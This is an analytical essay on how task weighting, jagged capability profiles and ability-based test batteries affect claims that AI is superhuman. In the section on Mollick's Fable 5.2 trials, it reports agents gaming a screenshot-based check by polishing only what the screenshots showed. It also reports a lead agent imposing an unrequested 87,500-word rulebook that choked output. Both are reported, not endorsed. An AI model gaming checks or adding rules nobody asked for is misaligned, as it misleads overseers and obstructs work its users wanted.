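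Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. How well people would score is unclear. Legg and Hutter call the human brain "quite specialised" for processing sensory input, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. Nobody can settle this exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. This mix therefore has weights but no human baseline, so it can't show whether a system is superhuman.

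The simplest environments also get almost all the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost every environment is more complex than that. A task as complex as running a company would presumably have almost no effect on the score.

The more damaging objection is that the measure still depends on a human choice, the programming language. Switching languages changes K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change how the agents rank. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple languages. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can be large.

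Leike and Hutter start with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under a given set of weights. They construct an environment that gives no reward after AIXI's first action and full reward forever after any other. They then choose a language in which this environment has such a short program that it receives 99.9% of the weight. Under the new weights, the same agent scores at most 0.1%, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 99.9%. With a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They agree that such languages are unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to identify a natural one.

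### Equal weights over every possible problem

The no-free-lunch theorems concern a mix in which every possible problem has the same weight. Suppose a learning program has studied some examples and must label three new ones as 0 or 1. There are eight possible sets of correct labels. If all eight are equally likely regardless of the examples the program has studied, each of its guesses is right in four of them, so it averages 50% whatever method it uses. A person or a coin flip would also average 50%, so no AI could be superhuman on this mix.

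This is correct, but it hardly matters for practical claims, because nearly all the problems in such a mix have no pattern. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* gives the example that, after 1,000 years of blue skies, giving every possibility equal weight makes a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

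Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) showed in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real datasets compress well, so they almost certainly don't come from an equal-weights mix. They also reshaped tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and neural networks designed for photographs still found the patterns. A preference for simple explanations seems to work across fields with little else in common.

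*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition for a no-free-lunch result in optimisation, the search for the best solution among many. All methods perform equally well on average only if the problems in the set are equally likely and shuffling which solution gets which score always produces another problem in the set. Igel and Toussaint consider this unlikely for the kinds of problem that people meet in practice.

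David Wolpert, who proved some of the best-known no-free-lunch theorems, doesn't think all methods are equally good in the real world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems matter chiefly as a tool for analysing unequal weights. But Wolpert has also defended equal weights as the average case and asked anyone who prefers other weights to justify them. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) replies that equal weights need a justification too. That seems right, and it means logic alone can't supply a default mix. This hardly matters for claims about work, since surveys can record what people spend their time on.

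### How small a change can reverse the verdict

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) starts from the dependence on the task mix and defines a system's generality as its expected score on a task drawn from a stated distribution, which is a weighted average. Whether a system is AGI then depends on the set of tasks, their distribution, the performance measure and the budget. These and the system itself fill five of the six blanks. Majumdar leaves out the sixth, the people used for comparison, because he thinks "human-level" is too vague to define anything, and uses fixed score thresholds instead.

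One of Majumdar's theorems generalizes the every-group condition by showing that a system's lowest average over all task mixes equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar also claims in the abstract that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. If averages were that sensitive, measuring them would be nearly pointless, since nobody knows the right weights exactly.

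A small change in the task mix can change an average score only slightly. The total variation distance between two mixes is the amount of weight that has to move to turn one into the other. Between the exam-heavy mix and the office mix it is 50%, because 35 points move from exams, and 15 from code, to open-ended deliverables. Moving an amount d of weight from a task with score p to a task with score q changes the average by d × (q − p). If scores lie between 0 and 1, this change is at most d. So the average never changes by more than the total variation distance, and shifting 1% of the weight changes it by at most one percentage point. The same limit applies to the share of tasks won.

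A pass or fail verdict can change suddenly when the average is near the threshold. In the invented example, moving weight from exams to physical work lowers the average fastest, by 0.9 points for every point of weight moved. The office mix is 2.25 points above the threshold of one half, so moving 2.5% of the weight brings it down to the threshold. The exam-heavy mix is 32.5 points above, so it takes 36% of the weight. Anyone who announces that a system is superhuman at most tasks could usefully also publish the smallest share of weight that would have to move to bring the average down to the threshold.

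Majumdar's own proof has the same limit. It requires the system to succeed on all but a small share δ of tasks, then moves weight onto a task the system fails. The theorem assumes that the amount moved is larger than δ. If the system may fail 10% of the mix and currently fails none of it, more than 10% of the weight has to move to disqualify it, which is not an arbitrarily small change. If it already fails 9%, a shift of just over 1% is enough. The proof of a companion theorem about robustness has a related gap, because it works only when the allowed share of failures is zero. Majumdar is right that a claim of AGI means little without a stated mix, but a system with a comfortable margin can still meet the requirement when the weights are off by a good deal.

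### Are people general?

The exam-heavy, office and whole-economy mixes contain only tasks that people do, which gives people an advantage. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and people mistake this for generality because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Training doesn't remove these limits. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but the paper argues that he is good only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better.

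Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who co-wrote the paper, was already making this case in December 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. They argued that brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

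The "tiny sliver" argument is weak because it counts all possible problems equally, and nearly all of them have no pattern that anyone could learn. Chess is a much better example because it has simple rules and plenty of structure, yet people are still bad at it compared with machines. Hassabis and Musk can reply that a person with unlimited time and memory would play perfectly, but no person has either.

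Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI should specialise too, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems. Goldblum and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because real problems share enough structure for one kind of model to do well on many of them. The argument from limited resources is more persuasive. A system that uses all its computing power for protein folding should do better at it than one that divides its power among many tasks. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that a general system could keep up by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, and a user who sees only the results would have no reason to care which kind of system produced them.

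If people are specialised, a list of "all cognitive tasks" arguably ought to include some that people can't do, such as predicting the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. If the whole-economy mix gained a fifth group made up of such tasks, and the AI always won on them, the average would pass one half once the group had about a third of the weight. Including these tasks would be strange when deciding whether AI can replace an office worker, but less so when judging a claim about intelligence in general.

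Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system qualifies if it can learn to exceed people at anything people can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They specify "useful" to exclude an endless supply of pointless tasks, but leave the word undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as candidate criteria, and call the choice largely separate from their argument. A claim about most tasks does depend on that choice, because it determines how much each task counts.

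## Uneven capability profiles

The choice of task weights matters because how well AI systems perform compared with people differs greatly from one kind of task to another. Researchers often call this unevenness "jaggedness".

Morris and colleagues measure unevenness with a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks. Each z-score compares the model with people and is capped at −3 and 3. A model that trailed people by the same amount on every task would have an index of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on visual puzzles, so its index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, so its index is 0.91.

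The cap can hide unevenness in strong systems. A model that was 10 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 3 ahead on puzzles would count as perfectly even, because both scores would be recorded as 3. Two tasks are also far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only as a worked example.

### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues introduced the idea of a "jagged frontier" in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

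One group of consultants did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as inventing a product and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. A second group had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet was deliberately misleading without details from the notes. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI.

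Both tasks were ordinary consulting work, and it wasn't apparent which one consultants would do worse with GPT-4. The experiment compared consultants who used GPT-4 with consultants who didn't, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 alone would have compared with a consultant. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the finding that professionals couldn't tell where the tool would fail has shaped most later work on the subject. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the phrase "jagged intelligence", which describes the same unevenness.

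### Domains, wordings and parts of a job

A profile can be uneven between domains, between near-identical tasks, or between the parts of one job.

*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) measured unevenness between scientific domains by giving 30 model variants 155 open-ended questions. Each model proposed ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and worse in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. Stronger models also varied more from question to question. Some of that extra variation comes from the scoring, because the count has no upper limit but can't go below zero, which leaves a model that averages two ideas little room to vary. The models were also old by the time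 the paper appeared.

AI systems can perform very differently on near-identical tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this.

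Disguising a problem can have the same effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces results in which GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 block-stacking puzzles, but only 12 when researchers scrambled the descriptions to hide the structure. A conventional planning program solved 28 either way. People might also do worse on scrambled puzzles, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than people at solving them.

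AI systems can do well on parts of a job and still fail at the whole job, as tax work shows. Stanford HAI reports scores of 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents whole tax assignments, which require them to investigate a client's records and spot issues the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading rubric. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

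These figures conflict less than they seem to. An agent that gets each of ten independent parts of a task right 80% of the time will get all ten right only 11% of the time. The tests also differ in difficulty and in the models they cover. Surge AI made its own benchmark and sells data to AI developers, who have more reason to buy if models do badly. Even so, scores for whole tasks matter because a client needs the whole tax return to be right.

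One missing ability can keep AI from finishing a job it otherwise does well. *The Shape of AI*, a summary of an earlier essay by Ethan Mollick, gives the example of a systematic review, which requires emailing other researchers for unpublished data. An AI that can't do this can't finish the review. Fixing such a bottleneck can suddenly make AI able to do the whole job. When Google's image generator became good enough to draw slides, AI systems could make high-quality presentations, although nothing else about them had changed.

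### Peaks and low points in late 2026

AI systems have their strongest results in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Open problems are a demanding comparison because they measure AI against mathematicians who tried and failed to solve them. But "helped" leaves it unclear how much the AI contributed.

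Anthropic's models have also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a language that lets a computer check every step. The first translation took 11 days and relied on a purpose-built framework and guidance from a human researcher. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article, 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2 later did it in 30 hours with almost no human help. Mathematicians already had the proof, so the achievement shows speed and accuracy rather than an ability to discover new proofs.

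Programming is another strong area. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents worked on it for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage and windows. The article includes no human team's result for comparison.

Many of the low points are in visual tasks. Stanford HAI reports that in March the best model read 50.6% of the clocks in ClockBench correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while the models' was between one and three hours. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model had reached 66.7% by September, up from 13.3% a year earlier. The table adds two tests with human scores: ActiveVision, from *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), and Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench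 2*, in which agents draw floor plans from photographs of flats.

| Test | Best AI system | People |
|---|---|---|
| ClockBench, March 2026 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| ClockBench, September 2026 | 66.7% | 89.1% |
| ActiveVision, July 2026 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 (1 is perfect) | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The human baselines are small, with five people for ClockBench and three for ActiveVision, but the 85-point gap on ActiveVision is far too large for sample size to explain. The ActiveVision test predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, which might do better.

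AI performance on physical tasks is also uneven. In a contest set in simulated homes, the best team completed 12.4% of the household tasks, or about 26% of the goals when partial progress counted. In its summary, Stanford HAI describes this result as robots succeeding in only 12% of "real household tasks", although the homes were simulated. On a simulated test of short tasks such as stacking objects, the best method succeeded 89.4% of the time. Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week by late 2025, mostly in good weather and with people available remotely to help.

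Speed can also be a weakness. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, describes Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 games and web tasks, such as buying a ticket before it sells out, in which an agent can fail by acting too late. Clark concludes that language models are very bad at these tasks.

No single system has all these peaks and low points. The household robots, the driverless cars and GPT-6 Astra are different systems.

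### Taste and judgment

Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor and one of the researchers behind the consultant experiment, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he defines AGI as matching most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer" and judges Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He deliberately excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he points out, most actual jobs.

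In April 2025, Mollick called o3 and Gemini 2.5 "Jagged AGI" because he found them superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to tell which was which (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, he thought simple errors were no longer the main problem.

Several of the trials went very well. Fable 5.2 turned a tiny USB keyboard into a games console with six games, on the first try and without public instructions. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to design a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced that plan, but he stopped the trial before finding out whether the model could run the business.

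The gaps appeared when the model built a website recreating a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained the poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick noticed it.

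In a larger project, according to 新智元, teams of Fable 5.2 agents built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. The quality varied, and three teams separately built a whirlwind of animals, so Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. The agents decided that a new version of a world must beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, and some teams then improved only what the screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and wrote a rulebook that nobody had requested. Over 12 days, the rulebook grew to 204 sections and about 87,500 words, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to around ten.

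Mollick had the model assemble a team of outside "consultants", whose plan brought output back above 30 a day. A research paper in the same trials grew to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding analysis and never cut anything. Nearly every project had AI critics or judges, but none checked whether the work was too long or dull.

These are one person's impressions, with no blind grading and no experts doing the same tasks. Mollick also takes some of the blame for the rulebook, because "polish" was a vague instruction.

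### Where the unevenness comes from

One proposed cause of this unevenness is that developers can reward a model only where they can check its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker can score millions of attempts quickly, but no program can reliably tell whether a website about Auden is joyless. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may increase jaggedness, though they didn't test it.

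The theory that AI systems do best where answers are easy to check fits their performance in mathematics and matters of taste well, but it fits clock reading badly, because the right time is as easy to check as a sum. Easy checking probably helps a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole profile.

Another explanation is that some human abilities leave little trace in the text that models learn from. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) lists several, including social reasoning, lifelong learning and metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and changing course when it goes wrong. People rarely write down the moment they realise a plan isn't working. In one of the paper's tests, leading models of late 2025 had to build a web app for practising chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a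 board with draggable pieces, but often filled it with impossible positions. They could have checked the positions with a chess library the app already used.

Mineault and colleagues also look at how success falls as tasks get longer. If every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people, so people's success rate falls more gradually than models' does. Mineault and colleagues think metacognition helps people recover from mistakes. But a mixture of careful and careless workers would produce the same pattern even if nobody recovered, because the careless ones fail early and the careful ones carry on.

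The metacognition theory fits the 182-page paper and the rulebook fairly well. It fits the clock example less well, because the classification that Mineault and colleagues adopt puts visual perception among the abilities AI has largely mastered.

That classification looks too generous. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that Anthropic's models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the label, but their accuracy fell sharply when the pointer stopped short of it, as an hour hand does. Stanford HAI describes a study in which training on 5,000 artificial clock images improved models' performance on familiar styles but not on real photographs or clocks with thinner hands. Models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed.

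Making more tool calls doesn't reliably raise scores either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reading scientific images, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored almost the same. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three tries. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which uses architectural drawings, schematics and medical scans, Fable 5.2 led with 57% on the harder grading criteria. Neither score compares models with people. The tie on floor plans also shows that weak perception doesn't affect every visual task.

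Some visual errors come from what is common in the training data. Advertisements usually show watches set to 10:10, and *It's Always 10:10* (2026) found that image generators tend towards that time whatever the user requests. Rewording the request helps only a little, but giving the generator a reference image helps much more.

The last proposed cause is missing memory. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so a new session starts with no record of the previous one unless the harness supplies it. Without that record, a model told on Monday that a client hates pie charts would, unlike a new employee, have to be told again on Friday. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, one of the ten domains it scored. Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, which suggests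 how much continuity can matter, though only within a single test.

Harnesses can partly make up for this with notes. The agents in Blueprint-Bench 2 carry lessons from one flat to the next in a notepad. But the model has to reread its notes, which count toward the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Mollick's rulebook served as notes of this kind, and reading it used up a large share of that limit.

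### Why a high average can be hard to use

Suppose an AI does 95 out of 100 tasks correctly, each task takes a person an hour, and an unnoticed error would be expensive. A user who knows which five tasks the AI will fail can do those five by hand in five hours. If the user doesn't know, and checking each answer takes half an hour, checking all 100 answers and redoing five takes 55 hours, which is 11 times as long for the same AI accuracy.

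Gans turns this into an economic model. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers at scattered points. Between two known points it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one to the other, while the true answer wanders at random. At distance a from one known point and b from the other, the expected squared error is

a × b ÷ (a + b)

so the AI is most likely to be badly wrong in the middle of a wide gap. Averaged over a gap of length X, the error is X ÷ 6. Relying on the AI is worth 1 − error ÷ q, where q is larger when mistakes matter less, and not using it is worth zero.

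Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Half of the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so someone crossing it experiences an average span of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered completely at random, a typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

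If q is 1, the AI is worth using on spans of up to 6 metres. A user who sees only the 5-metre average would use it for every task and lose an average of 0.13 per task (1 − 6.8 ÷ 6 ≈ −0.13). A user who knows which spans are short would use it only there and gain an average of 0.13 per task, counting declined tasks as zero. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the AI worth using everywhere, although 80% of tasks still fall in the longer spans. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while headline scores improve.

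Part of the paradox comes from a badly weighted test. The 5-metre figure counts every span once, while a benchmark sampled from the tasks users have would give 6.8 metres. Gans also assumes that tasks fall evenly along the line, whereas real users learn to give AI the work it does well. The paper doesn't test the model on data. Even a properly weighted average wouldn't show users which answers to trust, and Gans shows that learning this from experience is slow when tasks differ in many ways, as most office tasks do.

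### People are uneven too

Morris and colleagues accept that jaggedness is a human-centred idea, since they call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. If the AI's pattern were the standard, people would be the jagged ones, able to read a clock at a glance but hopeless at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads. People's lead over the AI also varies from task to task by exactly as much as the AI's lead over people. Mollick makes a similar point about the rulebook, joking that if building a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people would fail the test too.

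The objection is right that uneven capabilities don't prove low intelligence, but it gives less support to a claim about paid work, because employers designed today's jobs around what people can do. They expect the same tax adviser to calculate correctly and to notice what the client forgot to mention. Companies could reorganise the work so that an AI calculates and a person looks for what's missing, which would make the AI's weaknesses matter less, but those would be different jobs, done by people and AI together.

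People's abilities are also uneven, but in more familiar ways. A programmer who can build a chessboard with draggable pieces will almost certainly check that the positions are legal. Employers rely on such connections between skills when they use an exam or an interview to predict how someone will do a job. These connections are much weaker for AI. A mathematician who solved a famous open problem could presumably learn to do a tax return, but an AI's proof is poor evidence that it can do one.

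## Tests modelled on human cognitive abilities and the single scores made from them

Psychologists have spent more than a century studying which human abilities are correlated, and some AI researchers use the results to choose a task mix. They list the mental abilities that people's jobs draw on, such as memory and reasoning, rather than the jobs themselves, and test an AI on each ability. If the list is right, a fairly short set of tests could stand in for a very large number of tasks, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

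### Where the list comes from

Psychologists give a large group of people many tests and look for scores that correlate. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to know more history, and people who are quick at finding a symbol in a grid tend to be quick at copying digits. Psychologists then use factor analysis, a family of statistical methods, to explain these correlations with a smaller number of underlying abilities.

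The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organizes the results of this work into three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top layer is general intelligence, which is included because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. *A Definition of AGI* calls the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow it to some degree.

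### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, uses the theory to score AI systems against its standard for AGI, a well-educated adult. The paper adapts the theory's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total, and grades two OpenAI models. The table shows each result as a percentage of the domain's maximum.

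| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 20 | 40 |
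| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 available points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70.

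Each domain consists of smaller tests with their own weights, and some of the weights are odd. Speech recognition is worth 4% of the total, calculus 2%, and drawing circles with a mouse 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their weights are one of many possible choices.

The total measures only how much of the human range an AI covers. It can't show that a system is superhuman, because every domain has a maximum score. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points in mathematics in 2025, and a model that proved famous open problems would get the same score.

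The human standard is also less definite than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college education. An adult who had forgotten calculus and couldn't tell which of two notes was higher would score below 100%, though few people would say that person lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

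*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples, but not a fixed set of questions. Graders use the best tests available at the time, so two graders could give the same model different totals. But the lack of fixed questions also makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

GPT-5's successors would probably do better in several domains. For example, GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. On its test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% but still high. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of admitting that it didn't know, out of all those it failed to get right.

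### Google DeepMind's percentiles

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different list of ten faculties in March 2026, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several of the others at once. They left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want evaluators to measure it throughout.

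One proposal is to test an AI on private questions that it can't have seen in training, and to have an independent organisation check both the questions and the results. The tasks should vary in format and include some that people find easy. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. For each of ten cognitive faculties, the evaluator calculates the percentage of these people that the AI outperforms. The ten percentiles are reported as a profile and are not combined into an overall score.

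A percentile profile suits a claim about superhuman AI much better than the 57% does, because each percentile shows what share of people the AI beats. A system just above the median in all ten faculties would lose to almost half the sample in each one, but few people could match it in all ten. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in everything. If the scores followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would be.

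Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, which would match almost anyone in the sample. They would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

The three profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe hypothetical systems. Profiling real systems requires tests that didn't exist in March, particularly of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google therefore launched a public contest to design tests of those five abilities, with $200,000 in prizes. The deadline for entries was 16 April, and the winners were due to be announced on 1 June.

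An AI's memory would probably score differently under the two frameworks. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and search tools as "capability contortions", which use one strength to hide the lack of another. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including any built-in tools, however it remembers. An AI with a good notepad might therefore score close to zero for memory storage under the October 2025 framework and beat most people under DeepMind's.

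Testing the whole system makes more sense for a claim about getting tasks done. A client doesn't care whether an assistant remembers her preferences or looks them up. Hendrycks and colleagues also make the practical argument that long inputs require a lot of computation and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated context, but a test with tasks that long would expose the failure. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with their approach. A test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if the system can search the web.

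### Matching abilities to jobs

Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to real work. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues attempted this in August 2026 in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

The researchers started with 18 abilities and about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much of each ability every question required, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models' ratings hardly agreed for two abilities, so the researchers dropped those and merged the other 16 into eight groups. A statistical model then estimated an AI's level in each group from the questions it got right. For instance, an AI that usually passes questions needing a little planning and fails those needing a lot gets a low score for planning.

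The researchers profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI and found that they had similar strengths and weaknesses. The systems were generally strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning actions, reasoning about causes and the uses of objects, and keeping track of things that are out of sight (object permanence).

Separately, 410 employees in six kinds of work picked the five most important activities in their jobs from a list of 18. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowledge of procedures ranked highest for nearly every activity. Combining these points with the AI profiles gave each system a suitability score for each activity. At one company, communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities for using AI, while problem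 solving and computer use were important but suited the six systems less well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. The study compares AI systems with one another and not with people, so this result doesn't contradict the idea that the answer depends on the task mix. One system can be ahead of another at everything while both beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others. Prunty and colleagues would like to profile human workers in the same way, which would allow a comparison between AI systems and people.

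The suitability scores aren't probabilities of success, because employees said how important an ability was, not how much of it the work demanded. An ability can be essential to a job that needs only a modest amount of it. The questions were also mostly text, and the researchers tested models without the tools and notes that a working agent would have.

The profiles depend heavily on the statistical model too. On average, the systems correctly answered 59% of the questions that needed factual memory and 57% of those that needed planning, but their estimated abilities were far apart, at 5.59 for factual memory and 1.99 for planning on a logarithmic scale. Nearly every question needed both abilities, so Prunty and colleagues had to use the model to infer which one caused a failure. They checked the method on simulated AIs with known profiles, and it recovered them well. But the simulation relied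 on the same assumptions as the analysis, so it doesn't show that real AIs fail in the way the model assumes. The planning weakness may be real, but this study alone is not strong evidence for it.

### Do human abilities fit a machine?

A more basic objection to borrowing from human psychology is that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities come from correlations among people's test scores, and machines' abilities need not correlate in the same way.

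A person's test score is evidence of abilities beyond the test itself. Someone who can alphabetize a list of nonsense words in their head has a good working memory, which probably also helps them follow a complicated argument. A language model can reread the list in its input, so its success is much weaker evidence that it can follow such an argument. Prunty and colleagues give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A model might pass a theory of mind test by matching the story to similar ones in its training data, then fail in an unfamiliar situation.

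Factor analysis also finds an ability only if people differ in it. Practically every adult knows that a cup still exists when it is behind a cereal box. Everyone would get the same score on a test of this, so no factor would appear, but an AI might well fail it. Prunty and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where employers test for the skills that distinguish candidates and take for granted those all adults share. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by including very easy tasks, such as recognising everyday objects, but they can't use the theory to identify which easy tasks they have left out.

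The argument for modelling the tests on human abilities is that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to use those abilities as a checklist, but it doesn't show that the ten scores predict how an AI will do at anything else. The tests do measure many narrow abilities separately, so they rely less than an ordinary IQ test on the assumption that being good at one skill means being good at another.

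Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter in machines, and that machines will probably have abilities people lack. Their central hypothesis is that an AI with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The hypothesis doesn't require the machine to work like a person.

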